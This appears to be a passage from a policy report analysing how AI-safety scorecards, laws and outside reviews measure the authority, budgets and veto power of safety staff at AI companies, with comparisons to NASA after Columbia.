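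Until companies adopt something like this, raters should treat such language as a statement of intent. The Future of Life Institute concluded from the public messaging and commercial conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice. The Superalignment team's experience supports this conclusion, even though OpenAI's promise to that team included a number.

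### A different 20%

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that new monitoring of its models would add about 20% in computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is an estimate of what one safeguard costs, not a renewal of the 2023 pledge, which was also for 20%.

The Spanish technology site Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI's 20% figure refers to extra computing on top of the model activity it monitors, not to a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers being devoted to alignment. The figure varies with the task. Detectors that use little computing power scan the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for investigation. If the monitored activity took up a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring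 it would add about 2% to the company's total use.

The computing power for monitoring is nevertheless better protected than the Superalignment team's was. OpenAI requires monitoring for some kinds of training and testing of its most capable models, so a manager who took away the chips it uses would have to stop that work or break the rule. But this computing power covers only monitoring, so researchers who suspected a danger that the monitors could not detect would need to find chips elsewhere.

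OpenAI has also promised to spend more without saying how much. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company said it was "investing significantly more" in intervening quickly when its models misbehave.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the promise to give one of them, Apollo Research, "the tools and compute needed" for independent tests. The promise sets no amount, and it is unclear who decides how much computing power Apollo needs. OpenAI's own researchers had no comparable way to make a shortage public in 2023, but Apollo plans to publish the limits of its work, including questions it could not assess, so a serious shortage might become known.

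None of these promises reserves a fixed amount for OpenAI's safety staff or prevents managers from reallocating it.

### What NASA changed after Columbia

After the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts, NASA had to decide who should pay its safety staff. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

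The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report of August 2003 blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. One of the board's concerns was that the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. Pressure to save money and keep to the schedule could therefore affect safety judgments even if nobody intended it to.

The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's engineering standards and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule. The Board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office independent funding and authority over the shuttle's safety staff. It wanted a detailed plan for these changes before the shuttle flew again.

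NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority and changed how it funded safety work at its space centres, so that safety directors could decide where their staff were most needed. It also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which has its own money for independent tests and analysis. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, reorganised the technical authority in 2006 and gave the space centres a larger role in it. NASA's later management rules still require funding for the people who hold technical authority to be independent of the programmes they check.

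An early test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched and returned safely.

The shuttle programme did not control the two officials' money, which may have made them more willing to put their refusal on record. But separate funding did not give them a veto. The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit, so nobody can say how much the funding rules contributed.

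An AI company could copy the source of the money more easily than the rest of NASA's arrangement. The company's board could set the safety budget directly instead of leaving it to a manager with a release date to meet. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research departments in July 2026 seems to move away from this kind of separation, although OpenAI has not disclosed who divides the chips between safety and research.

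### Waste and isolation

One objection to protected budgets is that they waste scarce resources. A safety team may need thousands of chips in the month before a release and far fewer afterwards. If nobody else can use the spare chips, expensive equipment sits idle, or the team invents work that doesn't improve safety to avoid losing its allocation next year.

For computing power, this problem has a fairly simple solution. Software that manages large clusters can give the safety team priority over certain chips and let other teams use them when they are free. When the safety team needs the chips, the software pauses or stops the other jobs. The company loses little capacity, and product managers don't decide when the safety team gets its chips back. Salaries and posts are harder to lend and recall, so the board should review them regularly and cut them if the work no longer justifies the cost.

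The other objection is that a separate budget can isolate a safety team. Executives may point to the team's own chips as a reason to leave it out of important projects, or treat the reserved amount as the most the team can ever have. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that after the Superalignment team's leaders resigned, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research department instead of keeping them "cloistered". Critics doubted the company's motives, but the general argument is sound, because chips are of little use to a safety team that cannot get the newest model to test.

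However, researchers can work beside the people building a model while someone else controls their budget. NASA's engineers still worked closely with the shuttle programme after the programme stopped controlling their funding. A company could likewise place safety researchers in its development teams and let the risk officer decide how they use their reserved chips. It could also guarantee them access to new models and treat the reserved chips as a minimum, with a right to more when a test finds something unexpected.

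## How scorecards turn authority into grades

The most detailed public score sheet for the governance of AI companies, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, scores five companies on 20 criteria. The criteria and their weights match SaferAI's, and none of the criteria covers a protected budget. A company that reserved chips for its safety team would gain at most a little under the criterion for a risk officer "with sufficient resources", and that whole criterion is worth less than one point in a hundred. Because all the weights are public, readers can recalculate the scores and work out how much authority counts.

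### Rebuilding Anthropic's 48%

Risk governance makes up 25% of a company's total score. It has six parts, and each part contains between two and six criteria of equal weight. To get a company's governance score, a reader averages the criteria within each part, multiplies each average by the weight of the part and adds up the results. For Anthropic, the calculation looks like this:

| Part of risk governance | Weight | Anthropic's average | Contribution |
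|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 43.75% | 10.94 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 35% | 7.00 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.00 |
| Oversight | 20% | 50% | 10.00 |
| Culture | 10% | 63.3% | 6.33 |
| Transparency | 5% | 71.7% | 3.58 |
| Total | 100% | | 47.85 |

Anthropic's decision-making average comes from four scores: 25% for clear ownership of its main risks, 0% for a risk committee of managers, and 75% each for its rules on go/no-go decisions and on handling incidents. Its 50% for oversight is the average of 25% for a board committee, which it lacks, and 75% for a governing body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

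Anthropic's governance total rounds to the published 48%. OpenAI came second with 38%. Culture has only a tenth of the weight but accounts for about half of Anthropic's ten-point lead. It covers the tone leaders set, everyday attention to risk, and whether staff can speak up. Anthropic scored 90% for speaking up and OpenAI scored 1%. SaferAI's scale has no step between 0% and 10%, so the 1% may be a typo, but correcting it to 10% would add only 0.3 points to OpenAI's governance score.

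The ten-point gap is therefore a very misleading measure of how much power safety staff hold at the two companies.

### What a risk officer is worth

An executive risk officer is one of six criteria under advice and challenge. That part is 20% of governance, which is 25% of the total, so full marks for the officer add

0.25 × 0.20 × 1/6 ≈ 0.0083,

or about 0.8 points in 100. A board committee is one of only two criteria under oversight, so it adds 0.25 × 0.20 × 1/2 = 0.025, or 2.5 points. Nothing on the sheet explains why a board committee should be worth three times as much as a risk officer. The difference comes from how many other criteria share the same part.

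Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, which added about 0.6 points to its overall score. If the company had abolished the post, its overall score would have fallen by only those 0.6 points, unless the scorers had also lowered its marks elsewhere.

Eight of the 20 criteria concern who decides, who can challenge the decision and who can overrule it:

| Criterion | Most it can add to a total of 100 |
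|---|---|
| Clear owners for key risks | 1.56 |
| Risk committee of managers | 1.56 |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 1.56 |
| Executive risk officer | 0.83 |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 0.83 |
| People who can challenge management | 0.83 |
| Board committee overseeing risk decisions | 2.50 |
| Governing body outside the board | 2.50 |
| All eight, before rounding | 12.19 |

This is a generous count. A stricter count would include only the criteria closest to a deployment veto, a risk officer and a board safety committee, which are worth 4.9 points together. A looser count could add audits, worth another 5 points, but an auditor usually reports on a decision and cannot stop it. The eight criteria also leave out incident handling, systems for tracking risks, reports to the board, a central risk team, culture and transparency. Several of these help a person with authority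 use it well, but none gives anyone the right to decide.

Twelve points in a hundred may be enough for a scorecard that covers all of risk management. A company also has to know what its models can do, and an officer with every power on the list would be of little use without good tests. The weighting is harder to defend within governance. The eight criteria make up just under half of the governance score, so a company could score zero on all of them and still reach 51% with full marks on the rest. That would have put it ahead of Anthropic, the leader, even though nobody there had a recognised position from which to question a launch. No real company has this profile.

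The criteria are also easier to meet than the indicators of authority they resemble. A company meets the go/no-go criterion by clearly describing how it makes decisions and on what basis. Meta and Anthropic both scored 75% on it. Meta's current rule is clear, but it has the Chief AI Officer approve releases and gives the head of safety no veto. The sheet has no criterion for whether anyone can refuse a release that executives want.

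SaferAI's definition of a risk officer comes closer to describing authority. It requires a manager who advises on and oversees risk without owning the risks, and who has enough staff for the job. It does not cover who may dismiss the officer or whether the officer can meet the directors alone. For a board committee, SaferAI looks for a specific body at board level, preferably one that deals only with risk, and gives some credit for an active board that has no such body. It does not require the members to be independent or to see the evidence before a release.

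A company can therefore gain little by strengthening a body it already has. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety and Security Committee in July 2025, three months before the attorneys general gave the committee a right to approve releases. That right could have raised OpenAI's overall score by at most a quarter of a point. In practice it would have added nothing, because SaferAI scores frameworks and the right is in a legal agreement.

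### Why OpenAI beat Anthropic on advice

OpenAI scored 53% for advice and challenge and Anthropic 35%, although Anthropic scored 75% for having a risk officer and OpenAI scored zero. OpenAI led by 80 points for its Safety Advisory Group, by 50 for having people who can challenge management, and by 25 each for tracking risks and for reporting them to senior management and the board. Both scored zero for a central risk team. Across the six criteria, OpenAI's average was 17.5 points higher.

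This is compensatory scoring, in which strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. It suits criteria that assess roughly the same function. An advisory committee and a risk officer both bring safety concerns to executives, so a company with an excellent committee may need an officer less. OpenAI's lead is therefore reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the company organises advice.

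The average grade is a poor guide to who can stop a release, because 80 extra points for advice slightly outweigh 75 for an officer whose approval is required. If a scorecard added headcount to the same average, a large safety team could also offset a missing veto.

One alternative is to multiply scores instead of adding them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, mentions this option for graders who want a single grade across the rubric's three categories (effectiveness, adherence and assurance). Suppose one company scores 90%, 10% and 80% on these, and another scores 60% on each. Both average 60%, but the products are 0.072 for the first company and 0.216 for the second. The second company's result is three times as high because it has no serious gap.

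The formula they sketch also multiplies each category's score by a weight. The three weights would not make any category count for more, because they would multiply every company's result by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Graders who thought adherence mattered most would need another method, such as squaring its score.

Multiplication is also too blunt for the July 2025 sheet. All five companies scored zero for a central risk team, so they would all have scored zero for advice and challenge, and the ranking would have disappeared. A cap would work better. SaferAI could keep its averages but limit a company's governance score to, say, 50% until its framework identifies somebody outside the product and research leadership who can refuse a release. The exact limit would be arbitrary, but no more so than the current weights, and good marks for transparency could no longer hide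 the absence of a veto.

### One grade for resources and autonomy

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. They do not weight their seven criteria, though they concede that the criteria are unlikely to be equally important and that readers may average the grades anyway.

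Authority counts mainly under "empowerment", which combines resources and autonomy. An A means a framework fully satisfies the criterion, leaves almost nothing to improve and reflects effort that matches the stakes. An F means it fails completely and needs work in almost every part. Authority counts less under "compliance", where graders consider whether the framework makes clear who is responsible for it and whether separate people oversee those responsible.

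The rubric gives empowerment one of its seven grades, making it far more prominent than the risk officer is in SaferAI's ratings. It also covers whether safety staff can get what they need quickly, which SaferAI's criteria miss. Alaga and colleagues warn that red tape can slow a team down when it has to act fast, and the Superalignment team's quarterly requests for computing power are a good example.

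However, they recommend grading each criterion as a whole, because grading all 21 indicators would often take too long. A team with plenty of chips but an interfering product manager could then get the same C as an unfunded team that works without interference, even though their companies need opposite remedies. Graders could fix this with little extra work by publishing two grades for empowerment, even if they published only one for every other criterion.

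### Twelve frameworks and one risk officer

In a later round of scoring, Stelling and colleagues applied SaferAI's criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies, including those that xAI and Google DeepMind had rewritten in August and September 2025. Each criterion has a short checklist, and a company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% depending on how fully its framework meets the criterion. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others reviewed them for consistency across companies.

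The researchers check whether a company has a provision, not whether it would work. They give the example of a company that commits to outside audits and then picks auditors with too little expertise or independence. A company would also get the same points for a risk officer too timid to refuse anything as for one willing to refuse.

The study has some inconsistencies. For example, OpenAI's governance score is 35% in the summary but 39% in the detailed table. The individual scores add up to 39%, so the figures below come from the detailed table. The last two columns show how many of the 12.2 points for authority each company earned, using the same eight criteria as before.

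| Company | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, later round | Authority points, July 2025 | Authority points, later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% | 49% | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| OpenAI | 38% | 39% | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 12% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 15% | 15% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| xAI | 23% | 19% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In July 2025, xAI scored well above Google DeepMind on governance but earned less than half as many points for authority. Its lead came from audits, culture, incident handling and naming risk owners, and it scored nothing for any kind of oversight.

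Google DeepMind lost more than half of its authority points after its framework stopped naming the councils that might approve a response to a dangerous capability. Its score for an advisory committee fell from 90% to 10%, and its score for a governing body outside the board fell from 50% to 10%. The councils may have continued to work as before. If so, the scorers lowered the grades because the company disclosed less, which is fair in a rating of public commitments but is weak evidence of who held power inside the company.

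OpenAI's scores moved for a different reason. It gained 25 points on its go/no-go rules and lost 25 on whether it has people who can challenge management, yet it had not revised its framework since April 2025. The scorers probably read the same document differently the second time. Stelling and colleagues give a good reason for the lower mark, which is that OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. But the change also shows that a careful scorer can reasonably move a company by a whole step, so differences of a few points between companies mean very little.

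The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0% across all twelve companies. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Microsoft and Cohere each scored 25% for similar arrangements. Even Anthropic's policy did not make clear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge the people making them, and an officer who does both ends up checking their own work.

Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. An internal auditor works for the company but independently of the managers whose work they examine, and reports on whether the company follows its own rules. If executives bypassed a required safety approval, as Microsoft did with the early version of GPT-4, an auditor would be most likely to find out without a leak. Without an auditor, whoever holds a veto has to notice every attempt to bypass it themselves.

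Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Yet go/no-go rules were the strongest part of decision-making, with six companies scoring 75%. Both findings can be true under SaferAI's definition of the criterion, because a framework can set out the tests, the reports and the meeting at which executives decide without specifying whether anyone in that meeting has a veto.

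Some of the best scores for authority came from companies outside the leading group. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee of managers, which consists of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel, none of whom runs a product. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for board oversight because its board, or the board's risk committee, makes the final decisions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that leading developers could copy such rules. They also suggest that smaller companies may find ambitious promises easier because they face less pressure to carry them out. That explanation deserves some weight, because refusing a release is much easier when few customers are waiting for it.

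The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing rule for every criterion. It would get 78% for governance, compared with a median of about 20%, and 9.7 of the 12.2 points for authority, nearly twice as many as Anthropic. It would have Anthropic's officer and trustees, OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, and G42's committee of managers, but it might still have no one on its safety staff who could stop a release.

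Several companies have since replaced the documents behind these scores, and SaferAI has updated its ratings. Changes to the companies' rules could have moved some scores noticeably, but adding a single position would have had little effect. For example, Meta scored zero for a risk officer in both rounds, and even a generous 50% for the Director of Alignment and Risk in its 2026 framework would add only 0.4 points to its total.

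### Letter grades without weights

This kind of arithmetic is impossible for the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index, because its reviewers choose their own weights. Authority falls under two of the Index's six domains. "Risk governance" is one of four indicators under safety frameworks, and "company structure and mandate" is one of four under governance and accountability, where the other three concern whistleblowing.

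If the six domains and the indicators within them all counted equally, the two indicators would account for about 8 points in 100, which is between the strict and generous counts for SaferAI's sheet. But a reviewer could base almost none of the grade or nearly all of it on company structure, depending on how important they considered whistleblowing.

Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, and OpenAI got a C. The difference could come from the independence of Anthropic's trustees, the two companies' treatment of whistleblowers, or both. Meta's D+ is equally hard to interpret. The Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages people from criticising the company in public. This could have lowered the grade even if the Institute did not assess who approves Meta's models.

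Changes in scores over time are no easier to trace. OpenAI's overall score rose from 2.10 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition to 2.28 a year later, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Between the two editions, its safety committee gained the right to approve releases. Some reviewers may have credited OpenAI for that, but the company also led the 2026 edition on risk assessment, which would have raised its score anyway.

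The advantage of flexible weights is that a reviewer who discovers that a company's impressive board committee has never received a test result can mark the company down heavily, whereas a SaferAI scorer must keep to the framework and its fixed weight. The Institute could keep this flexibility and still publish a separate grade for each indicator. For now, its written recommendations, such as the advice that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, are more useful on authority than letter grades such as OpenAI's C.

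### Where the scorecards agree

SaferAI's criteria and the Index put the same two companies at the top, and then disagree completely about the other three that both cover:

| Company | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Index: safety frameworks | Index: governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 39% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 19% | D | F |
| Meta | 15% | C- | D+ |
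| Google DeepMind | 12% | C | C- |

The bottom three companies rank in reverse order in both Index columns. This is partly because the Index used evidence up to June 2026, after Meta and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks. The rest of the difference probably comes from what each scorecard counts. xAI earned much of its governance score with statements about risk owners, safety culture and whistleblower protection. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report its framework had led people to expect, but only the Institute's reviewers could mark the company down for it. The Institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

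AI Lab Watch, the scorecard that its author stopped updating in 2025, does little to settle the disagreement. In July 2025, its categories included planning for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks, but it is unclear whether internal governance still had its own category. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI zero, a very different order from the other two scorecards. However, a company can plan well for dangerous models and still leave every decision to its chief executive.

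The agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is less impressive than it looks. The Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for frameworks, so the first two columns are close to being two assessments of the same material. The governance and accountability grades are more independent, since the Institute chose those indicators itself and seven reviewers used their own judgment. But anyone assessing the companies' structures will consider Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's nonprofit and safety committee, which SaferAI had already credited under oversight.

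The ideas behind the scorecards have common roots too. Stelling and colleagues build on the rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, and take their criteria from the same tradition of risk management that produced bank risk officers and audit committees. If that tradition gives committees too much weight, every scorecard that borrows from it will do the same. Agreement between raters can therefore add little evidence. For example, the raters share the complaint that nobody knows who can halt a release at Google DeepMind, and they are almost certainly right, but they based it on the same vague phrase in the same document.

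## How far outsiders can check authority that exists on paper

A rater can use published frameworks, survey answers, press reports, staff testimony, court filings and audits to find out whether safety staff have real power. This list runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence of how a company uses authority in practice.

A published framework is the best evidence of formal authority. It can show that an officer must approve a release, but not whether anyone has sought that approval or whether the officer has ever refused it.

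Survey answers can cover matters that no company would put in a policy, such as how often executives reject the safety team's advice. But nobody checks the answers, and a company can leave a question blank if the answer would be embarrassing. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, takes the growing number of companies that answer its survey as a sign that they care, though they may also be responding because silence hurts their grades.

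Reporters have uncovered most of the known cases in which a safety team's authority failed, including the rushed tests of GPT-4o and the refused requests for computing power. But they hear mainly about conflict, because people have little reason to contact a reporter when everyone agrees to delay a launch by two weeks at the safety team's request.

Employees who speak under their own names are easier to judge than anonymous sources, and they often know who refused what. But they may have a grievance or a job to lose. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that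 his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a rater can no longer safely assume that employees who stay quiet are satisfied.

Court cases add penalties for lying and can force companies to hand over documents. Zico Kolter described his committee's two requests for a delay only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI. Raters should give less weight to a complaint, such as California's against OpenAI, because it contains only one side's allegations. Evidence from litigation also arrives late and covers only the issues in dispute.

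An audit provides the strongest evidence if the auditor can read internal records, interview staff and decide what to publish. The auditor can then compare the safety team's recommendations with the decisions that followed. An auditor who only confirms that the right documents exist adds little to what a careful reader of the framework already knows.

The Institute's grades rest largely on the weaker kinds of evidence. Axios notes that several of the Institute's reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. Their views matter more when evidence is thin, because if a company doesn't say whether its safety team has been overridden, a reviewer who trusts the company and one who distrusts it can draw opposite conclusions.

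### Two errors, and the record of no vetoes

A rater can give a company credit for authority that doesn't work in practice. For example, the Deployment Safety Board would have scored well in 2022, but Microsoft ran its test in India without the board's approval.

The opposite error is to mark down a company whose executives listen to their safety staff even though no rule requires it. Google DeepMind may be an example, if the councils that its framework no longer names still perform the same role.

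For the public, crediting a safety team with a useless power is a worse mistake than missing an unwritten one, because it reassures people about a protection they do not have. Missing an unwritten power mostly does some harm to the company's reputation, which the company can repair by writing down what it already does. The lower rating is also partly deserved, because if executives listen only out of respect for one person, the influence may vanish when that person leaves or falls out with the chief executive.

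Outsiders cannot tell from a lack of recorded refusals whether a company's safety staff are strong or weak. Every model may have been acceptable. Developers who expect a refusal may fix the problem before they submit the model, in which case a strong veto would rarely be used. The safety officer may also be too timid to refuse, or may never see the difficult cases.

A record with no refusals is weak evidence that an officer lacks real power. Suppose an officer with real power would refuse 5% of releases, and a powerless one would refuse none. The powerful officer would still have a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of approving ten releases in a row. A rater who started at even odds and saw ten approvals should then put the chance that the officer has real power at 0.60 / (0.60 + 1), or about 37%. If developers fix most problems early and the powerful officer refuses only 1% of releases, the rater's estimate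 falls only to about 47%.

A single safety team refusal that executives tried and failed to overturn would be stronger evidence of the team's authority than years of clean record. Smaller signs also help, such as extra tests that the team demanded or a launch date that moved because of those tests.

### Rules that their authors can change

Even a rule that works may not last, because the company that wrote it can usually change it. Anthropic is the best-documented case, partly because it publishes its old policies and a log of changes.

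In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment dates from the first version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

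Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument, repeated in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

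Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match those measures. It can also pause in other circumstances.

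The change weakened the position of Anthropic's safety staff. Under the old policy, an officer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a public promise, which executives would have had to break or openly revise. Now the officer often has to persuade them that pausing is wise while rivals continue. The board and the trustees must approve decisions that rely heavily on competitors' behaviour, which makes up for part of this loss. Anthropic may also be right about competition, and a promise offers no protection if the company making it doesn't expect to keep it.

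thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises on which people had relied and made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. In a second post, thezvi adds that since Anthropic can change the contents at any time, the policy ultimately rests on trust.

Anthropic's executives cannot change its Responsible Scaling Policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the trustees cannot veto a change, and the policy does not specify what happens if the officer opposes one. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and some revisions strengthened outside checks. In April, for example, the trustees gained the power to request an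 external review and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's response to a missed testing deadline illustrates why a safety team's authority is hard to check from outside. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It judged that this and several other lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. The reason was sensible and the disclosure was commendable, but Anthropic itself both assessed the lapses and changed the deadline.

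The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some cite what competitors do. OpenAI has a rule on relaxing safeguards after a rival's release, and Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

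Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since said they would support a coordinated pause. As the Institute notes, none has committed to move first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would make that judgment.

A rater can give a written power less credit when executives and a friendly board can remove it quickly. A rule would deserve a higher mark if changing it required the trustees' consent, or if it stayed in force for six months after the company announced its removal.

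### Does grading documents reward drafting?

A company can raise its score by adding a paragraph to its written policy without changing what happens in a launch meeting. A scorer who works from documents can't tell whether practice has changed until something goes wrong.

A written rule has some value even when the company wrote it to improve its rating. Employees can cite it in an argument, and journalists and former staff can measure the company's conduct against it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives the rules in those frameworks legal force.

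However, the law may discourage precise drafting. A company can be fined for breaking a promise that its head of safety must approve every release, so its lawyers will prefer a vague promise of "appropriate governance", which is almost impossible to break. Scorecards give more points for precise wording, which is useful because it counters this incentive, provided that raters don't confuse the wording with evidence that executives obey it.

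### What law and agreements require

Several laws and agreements now cover authority inside AI companies. They differ most in who gets to see the evidence.

| Rule | What it covers | Would it expose an override? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Responsibilities, resources and risk culture | Possibly, to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, including internal governance | Only if the override broke the framework and somebody reported it |
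| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Possibly, if auditors examine individual decisions |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not by itself |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements for safety authority. Under measure 8.1, signatories define who oversees, owns and monitors severe risks, and who independently checks the process. Measure 8.2 covers the resources for this work, including staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, which includes whether staff can challenge decisions and are independent enough to assess risks without bias. A company with a well-resourced safety team that is not allowed to contradict executives would satisfy 8.2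 but fall short on 8.3.

Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, including how they decided to go ahead. If a chief executive had overruled the head of safety, an honest report would have to mention it, and the AI Office could ask for more information. The code is therefore more likely than any other current rule to expose an override. But the public might never hear about it, because companies only have to publish summaries, with sensitive material removed.

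SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their frameworks. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But if a framework lets the leadership reject the safety group's advice, as OpenAI's does, rejecting it doesn't violate the framework and the company has nothing to report. The law's whistleblowing rules may help more. Large developers must give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous internal reporting channel, and must pass the reports to directors at least quarterly. An override could reach the board if an employee thought it created a serious enough danger and reported it.

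Illinois will be the first of the three states to require regular outside audits. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework should find a release that skipped a required approval. But an override that the framework allows could go unreported unless the auditor also describes how executives made each decision.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Their pledges include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators are in a weak position and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. A company could keep its pledge even if the auditor it hired never asked who made a decision.

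### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Under its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover whether the company's decisions were good. Anthropic has not promised to publish the results and does not appear to have published any.

This review could detect some overrides. If the chief executive went ahead with a release without the Responsible Scaling Officer's required approval, the reviewer would see that the approval was missing. But if the officer signed reluctantly after a week of pressure, the reviewer would find a valid signature and record that Anthropic had followed the procedure.

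Anthropic also lets outsiders comment on its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It must arrange a review if the trustees ask for one, although that review may be private. It must also arrange one if a report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but executives may already have approved the report.

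In November 2026, Anthropic made it harder to tell whether the rule on highly capable models applies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but the rule depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, so Anthropic could apparently announce that it had met the threshold without owing anyone a review unless the trustees requested one. The officer is responsible for interpreting the policy in such cases.

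Voluntary reviews have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could disagree because Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published review, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

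ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help rivals go faster. That is a reasonable concern about training methods, but it would not justify hiding who approved a release, because that information wouldn't help anyone build a model.

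METR's review covered only the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally, and an outside review of that process would be more directly relevant to the safety team's authority.

### Evaluators inside the companies

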